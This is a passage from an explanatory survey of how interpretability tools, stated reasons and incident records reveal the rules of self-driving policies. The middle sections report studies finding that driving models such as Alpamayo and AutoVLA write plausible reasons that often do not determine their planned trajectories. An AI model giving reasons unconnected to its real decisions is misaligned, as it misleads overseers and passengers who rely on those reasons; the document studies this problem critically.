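| 1 | yes | (4, 1) |
| 2 | yes | (5, 3) |
| 3 | no | (1, 1) |
| 4 | no | (2, 3) |

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and compares it with a threshold. Here the probe "pedestrian if the first number is above 3" is right in all four scenes. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains, so high accuracy on new scenes means the hidden state already contained the information in an easily readable form. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in 2016, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026).

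A control vector is the direction in which the hidden state moves when a feature appears. The average state above is (4.5, 2) with a pedestrian and (1.5, 2) without one, so the control vector is (3, 0). Adding it to scene 3 gives (4, 1). An engineer can run the remaining layers on this altered state and see whether the plan now includes braking.

For both tools, someone has to choose the feature in advance and label scenes. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small extra network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each hidden state as

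h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where most of the strengths z are zero. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few active directions. The dictionary can have more directions than the hidden state has numbers, which helps if the network has packed several features into the same numbers.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and a new scene has the state (3.5, 3.5). The autoencoder can represent this state as 5 × (0.7, 0.7), using one active feature instead of two. If the scenes that activate this feature most strongly all show wet roads, an analyst might name it "wet road". The probe would have classified the same scene as containing a pedestrian, because 3.5 is above 3.

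### Control vectors in motion forecasting

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) used all three tools on networks that forecast where road users will go next. A planner may rely on such forecasts, but the networks themselves don't drive. Their inputs are past positions and speeds, a map and the state of the traffic lights. Each hidden state consists of 128 numbers.

A probe of the hidden state in a network called RedMotion sorted speeds into four classes with 94.5% accuracy on Waymo's data and 75.3% on another dataset, Argoverse 2. Speed is one of the network's inputs, so finding it in the hidden state isn't surprising.

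The control vectors are more informative because they change the forecast. On Waymo's data, the change in forecast speed was almost proportional to the strength of the added "speed" vector, with a correlation of 0.988. Refining the vector with a sparse autoencoder raised the correlation slightly, to 0.993. On Argoverse 2, where the probe was less accurate, the correlation was 0.877. Taş and Wagner also roughly halved the future speeds in Waymo's validation data, which made the network's forecasts much too fast. Adding the speed vector at a strength of −50 reduced the average position error of the best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17 metres without retraining. They knew how much the speeds had changed, so this result shows that the vector can control the forecast, but not that the network can adapt by itself.

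The vectors' names are less reliable than their effects. Taş and Wagner built another vector that leads from "pedestrian" to "vehicle". It is only 10.9 degrees from the speed vector, presumably because vehicles move faster than pedestrians in the data. A step along either vector therefore also moves 98% as far along the other. An engineer who added the "vehicle" vector and saw the network forecast faster motion couldn't tell whether the network treats vehicles differently or had simply received a higher speed. Refining the vectors with the autoencoder reduced the angle to 7.8 degrees.

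### From a feature to a rule

If a feature is active whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the network might use it to brake, steer around the pedestrian, or predict where the pedestrian will walk. The network might also not use the feature for planning at all, as Alpamayo-1.5's collisions suggest.

The rule "the car brakes for pedestrians because of this feature" has two links. An engineer can test the link from the scene to the feature by adding a pedestrian to the image and watching the feature's strength. Testing the link from the feature to the plan means changing the strength directly, leaving the image alone and rerunning the later layers:

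effect = plan with the feature changed − plan with the feature unchanged.

If the planned braking grows with the feature's strength and disappears at zero, the feature influences braking. Large changes can mislead, however, because they may produce a hidden state that matches no real scene. The network's response to an empty motorway plus a very strong "pedestrian" feature, for example, may be a poor guide to ordinary driving. A further check would combine the two tests by adding the pedestrian to the image while holding the feature at the strength it had before. If the car then no longer brakes, the pedestrian's effect on braking passes through that feature.

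*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* tested both links on a small planner that picks one of 50 candidate trajectories. The researchers measured how much each feature changed under image edits that should make the car stop, such as turning a green light red. They also increased each feature by hand and measured the change in braking. The two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. How strongly a feature responds to a red light is evidently a poor guide to whether it makes this planner brake. The planner itself could still react sensibly. In one scene, changing the light from green to red changed its plan from driving on to a full stop.

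The study's features fell into four groups, and the most active group indicated whether the route went straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives the route as an input, so this only shows that it keeps the information. The accuracies for the three directions also imply that always guessing "straight" would be right in 78% to 89% of the scenes. When the researchers recombined images, routes and past motion, the route and past motion alone explained 67% of the variation in the features.

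### Features behind a planner's scores

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, came closer to a readable rule. They studied GTRS, a planner that scores each candidate trajectory on separate criteria, including progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. They trained an autoencoder with 256 features on the layer just before these scores. To measure a feature's influence, they replaced its strength with the feature's average over the dataset and recorded how much each score changed.

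One group of features was active when there was a car ahead. These features influenced the collision scores, more strongly for trajectories that would have hit the car, as an engineer would hope. But they also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network learned a correlation, because a close car ahead often means there is a junction or a queue at a light. Such a shortcut could be a problem when the policy's car is the first to reach a red light and has no car ahead of it.

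The evidence for this rule is weak. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether a car ahead raises or lowers the traffic-light score. It also used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most. GTRS scored 99.9% on traffic-light compliance in the benchmark, which leaves almost no failures that the shortcut could explain. A better test would compare scenes that have a red light and no car ahead with scenes that have a car ahead and no light.

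Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features, starting with one that had a negative influence on several scores. The overall benchmark score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without an autoencoder. Collisions and departures from the road became rarer, but the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The features therefore affect driving, but deriving a rule from them would require establishing what kind of scene activates each one.

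Even a complete list of named features could omit some of the information the planner uses. The autoencoder preserved 99.5% of the layer's variance, but inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to about 0.497, so the lost 0.5% evidently mattered to driving.

In a second planner, iPAD, removing the rear camera's image left all the feature activity unchanged. This is the study's clearest global finding, and it required no named features. It gives a short rule, that iPAD does not use its rear camera, which anyone with the model can check.

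### How driving models learn to give reasons

When a model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" before planning, the sentence seems to give us a rule without our having to extract it. How far to trust that sentence depends partly on how the model learned to write it.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the design of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. A vision-language model reads the camera images and the car's past motion and writes a short reason. A second component, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. Training reduces two separate errors, one between the text and a reference sentence and the other between the trajectory and a recorded path. Because the action expert has access to the internal representations of the images and past motion as well as the text, both errors can become small even if the trajectory never depends on the text.

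*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a hybrid labelling pipeline for producing the reference sentences. *More Than Meets the Eye?* used GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI, to write reasons for about 50,000 samples of human driving. GPT-4.1 received the images, a description of the scene and the path the driver went on to take, and had to explain that path. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of the results and sent back only two.

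That rejection rate shows that the reasons were plausible. But GPT-4.1 had been given the outcome it was explaining, and it had no information about what the driver had been looking at. A driving model trained on these texts learns to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations of human driving, which may have little to do with how the driving model computes its own trajectory. Zablocki and colleagues warned in their survey that designers can end up optimising after-the-fact explanations to persuade users rather than to describe the system accurately.

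Some developers train models with rewards for making what they write agree with what they do. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), Alpamayo-R1's training includes reinforcement learning that rewards consistency between reasoning and action, and another model, DriveMA, is rewarded when its stated manoeuvre matches its trajectory. This should make open contradictions rarer, but it doesn't ensure that the stated reason is the real one. A model that stops because of a parked van but writes "stop for the pedestrian" could still get the full reward, because its words match its action.

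### Does the plan follow the stated reason?

*More Than Meets the Eye?* trained planners with and without written reasons. In closed-loop tests over three seconds, the planner with reasons scored 92.4 and the one without scored 92.6. Replacing the decision in the text of the planner with reasons with an incompatible one from another scene lowered its score only to 92.2. Following the wrong decisions should have produced much worse driving, so the plan must have come mostly from something other than the written decision.

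Another test mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past motion, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. In every sample inspected, the model's text still gave the correct direction for the visible scene, but its plan went in the opposite direction.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* ran similar tests on published models. Each model wrote a reason for its plan in a scene, the researchers altered the text, and the model planned again from the same images. Any change of wording can shift a plan slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the average remaining shift on NVIDIA's recordings and, for comparison, the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often the original plan ended on the side, left or right, that the model had stated.

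| Model | Text deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Cameras blanked | Stated side reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.11 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Giving AutoVLA another scene's decision hardly changed its plan, even though its plan matched its words in 89% of cases, the highest rate in the last column. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so a command to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either causing the other. An auditor who checked only for agreement would have missed how little the stated decision affected the plan.

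Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the reverse. Putting a wrong decision in its text moved its plan by 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, so the text can influence the trajectory. But deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. One explanation is that the stated reason usually repeats what the action expert would infer from the images anyway, so it only matters when someone replaces it with a conflicting one.

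Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-1.5. According to the study, the version of Alpamayo-R1 tested was trained only on examples, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. That extra training may have strengthened the text's influence, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish this.

Both Alpamayo models reached the stated side about as often as expected by chance. Part of this could be an artefact, because some of their reasons describe a small nudge within the lane, and a nudge to the left on a road that bends right may still end on the right. Comparing the plan with the centre of the lane would be fairer. Even so, a passenger who read "left" or "right" on a display would have learned almost nothing about where the car would be a few seconds later.

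The same researchers removed the object that each model had cited, 425 in total, and had the models write and plan again. The new reasons no longer treated the object as present, so the text responds to the images. The plans didn't always follow the new decision. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. After the removal, it wrote that it would nudge left because of an entering vehicle, but its planned path stayed nearly the same. The researchers don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

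Two other studies suggest that a model can discuss causes without using them to decide how to drive. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), masking objects that should matter changed the models' decisions about as much as masking objects that shouldn't, whereas people changed their decisions only for the relevant objects. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and Rao (2026) asked 13 models questions about causes in driving scenes, and four scored below chance. How well a model answered didn't predict how accurate its trajectories were. With so few models, though, only a correlation above about 0.55 could have been distinguished from chance, so a weaker link could exist.

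### Removing the cited cause and asking again

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated the removal test. They applied it to general vision-language models and everyday photographs, not to driving policies. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
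2. A language model extracts the visual cause that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes that cause and leaves the rest of the image alone as far as possible.
4. The model answers and explains again, and a judge model checks whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited image.

An edit scores 1 if both fit and 0 otherwise. Over 120 questions, five models averaged between 0.44 and 0.67.

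*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), a larger version of the test, includes 80 questions about driving scenes, where an edit might turn a red light green. Six general models scored between 0.47 and 0.65 on these questions. All six are older models, and they only answered questions, so the scores don't show how faithful a trajectory planner's reasons would be. They also explained each answer after giving it, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. Alpamayo writes its reason before it plans, so the reason could influence the plan.

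The 2025 version requires the answer to change when the cited cause does. This penalises a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and rightly still answers "car" once the headlights are gone. The 2026 version allows an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation doesn't cite anything that has disappeared.

That change makes the test less useful for rule extraction, because a model can pass after giving a false explanation. Suppose a driving model stops only because of the car ahead but cites a pedestrian. Once an edit removes the pedestrian, the model still stops and now cites the car. Both new outputs fit the edited scene, so the model passes. Ding and colleagues therefore take a pass to mean only that the test found no inconsistency. A failed test is stronger evidence, but it may also mean that the model didn't notice the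 edit.

The scores also depend on the tools used. Replacing the language model that extracts causes and judges answers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.61 to 0.53. The automatic check on edits accepts an image if fewer than 30% of the pixels outside the target area have changed. In a street scene, a change within that limit could alter a second car or a traffic light. Human annotations give some support for the automatic judging. Two annotators agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic verdict matched theirs in 83 of those 88.

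### From one reason to a general rule

A sentence such as "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" is only a local explanation, even if a counterfactual test confirms it. An engineer could collect such sentences from thousands of scenes, but the collection would mainly summarise what the model writes, and exceptions to a rule would be hard to find. A model that drives through an occupied crosswalk may write that nothing needs attention, so a search for "pedestrian" in its reasons would miss that scene.

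Suppose a test set contains 300 occupied crosswalks. The model stops at 240 of them and cites the pedestrian as the reason at 200. When the engineer removes the pedestrian from these 200 scenes, the plan changes in 150. The collected reasons contain 200 examples of stopping for a pedestrian and no counterexample. But the model stopped at only 80% of the 300 crosswalks, and the tests confirmed that the pedestrian caused the stop at only half of the 300.

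The engineer could also ask the model directly in which situations it stops at crosswalks. None of the driving studies described here tests a model's stated general rules against its driving. The answer would be easy to get but hard to trust. The model probably has no access to its decisions in other scenes, and it was trained on plenty of text about how cars ought to behave, so it might just repeat the traffic code.

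An engineer could check the answer like any other proposed rule, for example with edits like those in GIFT's final stage. It would also help to ask the underlying language model the same question without any driving training. If the two answers match, the policy's answer probably came from general knowledge about traffic rather than from anything it learned about its own driving.

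## Whether rule summaries help people predict a driving model

A rule can pass every test against the network and still be useless to a person who misreads it. To check whether an explanation helps, researchers can show it to people and ask them to predict what the model will do in new scenes. Researchers call the ability to make these predictions simulatability. The person acts as a surrogate for the model, and their fidelity is the share of predictions they get right.

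People's accuracy at predicting a model depends on the scenes they are shown, as any fidelity figure does. If the model makes the right decision in 90% of ordinary scenes, a good driver who ignores the explanation and always predicts the right decision will be correct about the model in 90% of them.

### Forty people and the left-lane bias

Zemni and colleagues, in *OCTET*, chose their scenes so that good judgement wouldn't help. They used the "can turn right" classifier whose left-lane bias GIFT later found automatically, and recruited 40 volunteers who knew some deep learning. Each volunteer studied 16 photographs with the classifier's answers. Half of the volunteers also saw a counterfactual image for each photograph. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers for 12 new photographs, without counterfactuals.

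In both sets of photographs, the classifier was right half the time, whichever of its two answers it gave. A participant who correctly judged whether the car could turn right would therefore match the classifier in only 50% of cases, the same as by guessing.

| Group | Correct predictions | Found the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people without counterfactuals | 52.5% | 0% |
| 20 people with counterfactuals | 70% | 65% |

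The counterfactuals raised the average number of correct predictions from 6.3 to 8.4 out of 12. If they had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

The last column is a rougher measure, because participants described the classifier in their own words and anyone who used the word "left" counted as having found the bias. The answers printed in *OCTET*'s supplement suggest that this scoring was mostly fair. Of the 13 people who used the word, 12 linked cars on the left to the classifier's decision, and the other only mentioned that one photograph had no cars there. With 20 people per group, the true detection rate could be from about 41% to 85% with counterfactuals and up to about 15% without them, but these ranges are still far apart.

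Participants without counterfactuals also came up with rules. Some thought that yellow lines made the classifier answer "cannot turn right", another thought the lines had no effect, and one blamed the lighting. The group predicted barely better than chance, so these rules can't have helped much. One participant in the group with counterfactuals noticed the bias and guessed that the developers had mirrored training images without changing the labels. The bias actually came from a deliberate change to the labels. The participant could still use the rule to predict the classifier's answers, but would need to know the real cause to repair it.

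The study doesn't show that written rules help, because participants weren't given any. They had to work out the rules from pairs of images, and 35% of them missed the bias, which was the rule that mattered. The paper also doesn't report whether the people who found the bias made better predictions than those who didn't.

Zablocki (2025), in the symposium talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*, repeats these detection rates and adds a third, 100% "with GIFT explanations". The slide gives no number of participants for it. The 2024 preprint by Zablocki and colleagues describes no test of GIFT on people and cites the *OCTET* study for human results. The 100% therefore most likely means that GIFT's output contained the left-lane rule, which isn't comparable with the share of people who noticed something. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers would notice that rule beside GIFT's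 two more reasonable ones.

### Selected clips instead of rules

A policy summary is a short collection of scenes that show how an agent behaves, and viewers draw their own conclusions from it. The difficulty is choosing the scenes, since most driving is uneventful. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, picks scenes where the choice of action matters most. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this measure of a scene's importance:

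I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), with both taken over all actions a.

Q(s, a) is again the expected future reward after action a in state s. Suppose that on an empty road the expected rewards of the actions range from 19 to 20, so the importance is 1. Close behind a slow lorry, the expected reward might be 18 for changing lanes and only 3 for speeding up. The importance is then 15, and the summary would include this situation.

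For an agent that always chooses the action with the highest Q, this formula is identical to VIPER's weight for a state. HIGHLIGHTS therefore also misses habits that barely reduce the agent's reward. The method also needs estimates of future reward, which a network trained purely by imitation doesn't have.

Septon and colleagues tested such summaries on agents driving on a simulated highway. The agents drove differently because they had different rewards. For example, the "Good Citizen" earned 8 points for being in the rightmost lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, while "Fast and Furious" earned 1, 5 and 8 for the same things. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities. Some saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw scenes that the agent met often. Half of each group also saw bar charts that split each action's expected reward into its three sources, a technique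 called reward decomposition.

The bar charts helped participants more than the choice of scenes did. Septon and colleagues attribute a benefit to HIGHLIGHTS in a second experiment, which used the game Ms. Pac-Man, but not in the highway experiment. Combining bar charts with HIGHLIGHTS helped most when the agents' priorities differed only slightly. Participants with bar charts saw still images, while the others saw short videos. Stills show less of the driving, so this probably worked against the bar charts.

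*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested summaries that also show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A program forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it drive on normally for a few steps, and draws this alternative as a red rectangle moving away from the real car. Each summary contained only four such scenes, taken from 200 simulated drives, because pilot studies had shown that more scenes made the task longer and more tiring. In two studies, participants ranked the agents' priorities (changing lanes, speed or driving in the right lane), and those who saw both the alternatives and the reward bars did better than those who saw only one of them.

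Knowing an agent's priorities is not enough to predict its actions. A participant could correctly rank the right lane first for the Good Citizen and still not know how close it gets to a slower car before overtaking. The Ms. Pac-Man experiment shows this more clearly. One agent mostly pursued the ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, although each was worth less than anything else it could eat. Septon and colleagues had to watch several full games to find out what their own agents preferred.

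### Trees, programs and plain text

No published study appears to have tested how well people can predict a driving network's behavior after seeing a tree or rule list extracted from it. No user study has tested policy graphs either.

The closest substitute is an experiment in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), which asked 231 people online to predict what a car would do on a simulated highway. The car's policy was itself a small decision tree, so the explanation was exactly right and the experiment measured only whether people could use it.

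Participants watched the car for a minute. They then saw four eight-second clips, chose the car's next actions from five options, and rated their confidence. They answered the same four questions again with an explanation in one of four formats: the tree, a program of if-else statements, a description in ordinary prose, or a simplified and indented version of that prose.

People with the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people with ordinary prose, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and those with little computer-science experience predicted better with it than with either. A carmaker that gives its engineers and passengers the same rulebook might therefore serve one group badly.

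No group answered the questions twice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of any improvement came from a second try. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats.

These trees were tiny. The form on which people had originally written them had room for 15 nodes, whereas VIPER's best Pong tree had 769. A larger tree usually copies a network better, but people will make more mistakes when they use it. Suppose there are two possible actions, the rule list has fidelity f, and a reader applies it correctly in a share u of scenes. If the two kinds of error are independent,

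reader's accuracy = f × u + (1 − f) × (1 − u).

The second term covers cases in which the reader misapplies a wrong rule and happens to predict correctly. In an invented example, a short list with 85% fidelity that the reader applies correctly 95% of the time gives an accuracy of 81.5%, while a long list with 97% fidelity that the reader applies correctly only 75% of the time gives 73.5%. The rule set with the highest fidelity may therefore not be the best one to give to a person.

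### Concept explanations in a real car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested explanations on a self-driving car from Motional. The car's experimental planner scores 146 candidate trajectories and picks the best. They replaced the final scoring layer with two new ones. The first estimates how strongly concepts such as "close to cyclist" apply, and the second scores each trajectory using only those estimates. A screen in the car showed the concepts as percentages. In simulation, the new planner drove almost exactly as well as the original.

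An experienced safety driver then took the car around a closed course and a private lot. Three situations changed the driver's mind:

| What the car did | What the driver believed | What the screen showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before a passenger pick-up zone | The zone made it stop | "Close to another vehicle" | The driver moved the car away from parked cars, and it drove on |
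| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone made it stop | "Approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none | The team removed the cone, and the car stopped there again |
| Stopped safely for a cyclist | The car was handling cyclists well | "Close to cyclist" below 1% | The driver began the tests at lower speeds |

The cyclist case is the most useful for anyone trying to infer a learned policy's rules, because "It stops for cyclists" was true of the car as a whole but not of its planner. The planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and produced trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system stopped the car. The driver couldn't have learned this by watching, and the low percentage on the screen justified the extra caution.

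However, the screen did not reliably describe the traffic. On held-out data, the classifier's label "close to another vehicle" was correct only 10% of the time. The explanation may still be faithful, because a planner that wrongly detects a nearby car may really stop for that reason. But a driver has to read the percentage as describing the planner's calculation rather than the traffic.

In the pick-up zone, the car also ran a different version of the system, in which the original planner drove and the concept classifier ran alongside it, so the displayed concept had no direct influence on the decision. The evidence for the parked cars comes from moving the car, which may also have changed its position relative to the zone, so the experiment that removed the cone was better controlled.

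The three incidents had no control group, and nobody recorded the driver's predictions before and after. Kenny and colleagues therefore showed videos of the incidents to 120 people online. Half received the concept explanation, and the others read only that the car had learned from human demonstrations. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with the concept explanation and 5.46 without it.

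Participants didn't have to predict anything, though. Someone who has just read that the car stopped because of a nearby vehicle will naturally agree less that the pick-up zone was responsible. Kenny and colleagues partly recognized this problem and chose not to ask about the driver's corrected belief, because the explanation practically stated it. A stronger test would have been to show participants a new scene with a pick-up zone and no parked cars, and ask whether the car would stop.

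### Persuasive but wrong

The online study originally had a fourth incident, in which the car braked for no visible reason and the screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle". Kenny and colleagues later found that the car had braked because the component that proposes trajectories failed, not because of this concept. They left the incident out of the main results, but mention in the appendix that the explanation significantly shifted people's answers there too.

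This is the best direct evidence from driving that people can believe a readable explanation even when it gives the wrong cause. Participants may have exchanged one mistaken belief for another. The rating scale couldn't show this because it measured only how far they had moved from the first belief, not how confident they were in the new one.

Evidence on confidence comes mostly from outside driving. *ACTER* (2024) cites earlier work on classifiers in which counterfactual explanations increased false confidence compared with explanations that offered no alternative. In its own study, people saw crashes on a simulated highway. Some were told which earlier action was to blame, and others were also told which action would have prevented the crash. The extra information didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct the failure. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews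 similar experiments and finds mixed results. In one, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's predictions, and participants followed an app's advice even when it was wrong.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) asked 240 people to identify which features an image classifier relied on. People who compared images with the classifier's predictions did better than those given concept-based explanations and about as well as those given counterfactuals. In *OCTET*, by contrast, people with only images and predictions found nothing. This may be because Sixt and colleagues used synthetic images in which they controlled each attribute, whereas a street photograph contains dozens of things that might matter.

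*OCTET*'s counterfactuals improved people's predictions on scenes chosen so that common sense would give the wrong answer, so they did more than reassure people. Tambwekar and colleagues' trees also increased the number of correct answers, but their study's main score is less convincing. It adds the stated confidence for each right answer, subtracts it for each wrong one, and compares the totals with and without the explanation. A person who gets three of four questions right both times, but whose confidence rises from 0.4 to 1, gains 1.2 points without predicting anything better. In the same study, people who had first watched the car reach the finish line had a better attitude towards it than people who had watched it crash, although both videos showed the same policy. The choice of video made no detectable difference to their predictions.

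A summary can make people's predictions more accurate and still be dangerous. Suppose a car stops at 95 of 100 occupied crosswalks, and its safety driver has read that it always stops. The driver's predictions will be right 95% of the time, probably more often than before, so the driver will have good reason to feel confident. But the predictions will be wrong at all five crosswalks where the driver needs to brake, and a less confident driver might have been ready to do so.

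An experiment could measure this directly by giving some participants a false summary, such as "only cars on the right matter" for the turn-right classifier. Researchers would compare their predictions and confidence with those of people given GIFT's three rules and people given no summary. They would need to score the photographs with a car on the left separately, because an average over all scenes could hide the harm.

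## Rules inferred from the incident record of deployed fleets

Regulators, police and school districts usually can't run a carmaker's network or edit its input, so they collect complaints, crash reports and videos and look for recurring situations. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does most of this work. It investigates suspected defects in vehicles on the road and can press for a recall. For driving software, a recall usually means an update that the cars download.

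### Tesla's rolling stops

In January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars because its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could roll through all-way stops, which are junchtions where every road has a stop sign. Nobody had to infer this rule, because Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) sets it out in seven conditions:

The car may drive through an all-way stop without stopping if the driver has enabled the feature, the car is moving at less than 5.6 mph, the software detects no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility is sufficient, and every road into the junction has a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise, it stops.

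Engineers had programmed this feature and released it in October 2020. The limit of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, a round number, so somebody presumably chose it. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or field reports related to the feature, and made its decision after two meetings with NHTSA. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there were no safety issues, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The fix was an update that switched the feature off.

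An outsider would have struggled to work out these conditions by watching the cars. The driver's setting is invisible from the street, and the recall report doesn't define "relevant" or "sufficient".

A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD Beta software. Fortune (2023) cites examples from the recall notice, which again include incomplete stops, as well as driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla had already switched off the programmed feature that made cars roll through stop signs, so something else in the software was evidently causing incomplete stops too.

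### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a broader investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. It had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main patterns. Nineteen complaints and media reports alleged that cars drove into junctions against a red light, and six reported crashes followed this behaviour. In 22 reports, cars entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Eleven reports concerned cars that drove straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some reports fall into more than one group.

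Some of the cars that ran a red light appeared to have stopped completely first. A car that never detected the light would be less likely to stop, although it could have stopped for a vehicle ahead.

The best evidence for a general rule came from Joppa, Maryland, where several incidents occurred at the same junction. NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable, but the cause could have been the position of the lights, the angle of the roads or an error in Tesla's map. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action at this junction, but didn't specify what Tesla had done. If Tesla corrected the map there, the cars could still run red lights at similar junctions elsewhere.

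Tesla released an FSD update the week the investigation was reported, according to Carrier Management (2025). NHTSA had 80 reports by 3 December, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). That increase doesn't establish that the violations continued after the update, because news of an investigation encourages people to report older incidents and the letter doesn't date the new complaints.

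Neither document says whether engineers programmed the behaviour or the network learned it. Version 12 replaced much of Tesla's hand-written code in 2024, so recent violations probably come from a learned policy. But some reports may concern older code, because the investigation covers every version of FSD. Driving straight on from a turn-only lane was already among the faults in the 2023 recall, before version 12, so the same fault description can fit both a programmed rule and a learned one.

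Reports can also be wrong about whether the person or the system was controlling the car. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman, local authorities first said the driver-assistance system had been engaged. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

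A general rule can reach the regulator on the basis of very few reports. A petition in September 2026 alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, the petition linked to three social media videos, and NHTSA's own tally lists four incidents for a fleet of about 1,000 cars. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

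### Waymo and stopped school buses

The Waymo investigation began with a single video of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet at about 2,000 vehicles, driving a total of about two million miles a week. Given that mileage, NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened. The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus-camera video, which showed violations that no bus driver had reported. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* counts 20 since the first week of classes in August. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office,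 cited 19 in an email to Waymo.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

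This behaviour seems partly designed and partly learned. Engineers chose the goal of not blocking buses, while the predictions probably came from a neural network, since Waymo describes its prediction system as a learned model. The recall report doesn't confirm this, or explain why Waymo's separate check against traffic laws let the cars proceed, if it was already in use.

Waymo's explanation fits the Atlanta video, in which the car had stopped close to the front of the bus, but it may not fit every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the Austin district alone had documented 19 violations. Some violations may not have led to a citation. But if the Austin count includes violations from the first week of classes, those happened before the August release was widely deployed in mid-September, and probably had another cause.

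The fix, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, prioritized staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. When Waymo announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would keep operating in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

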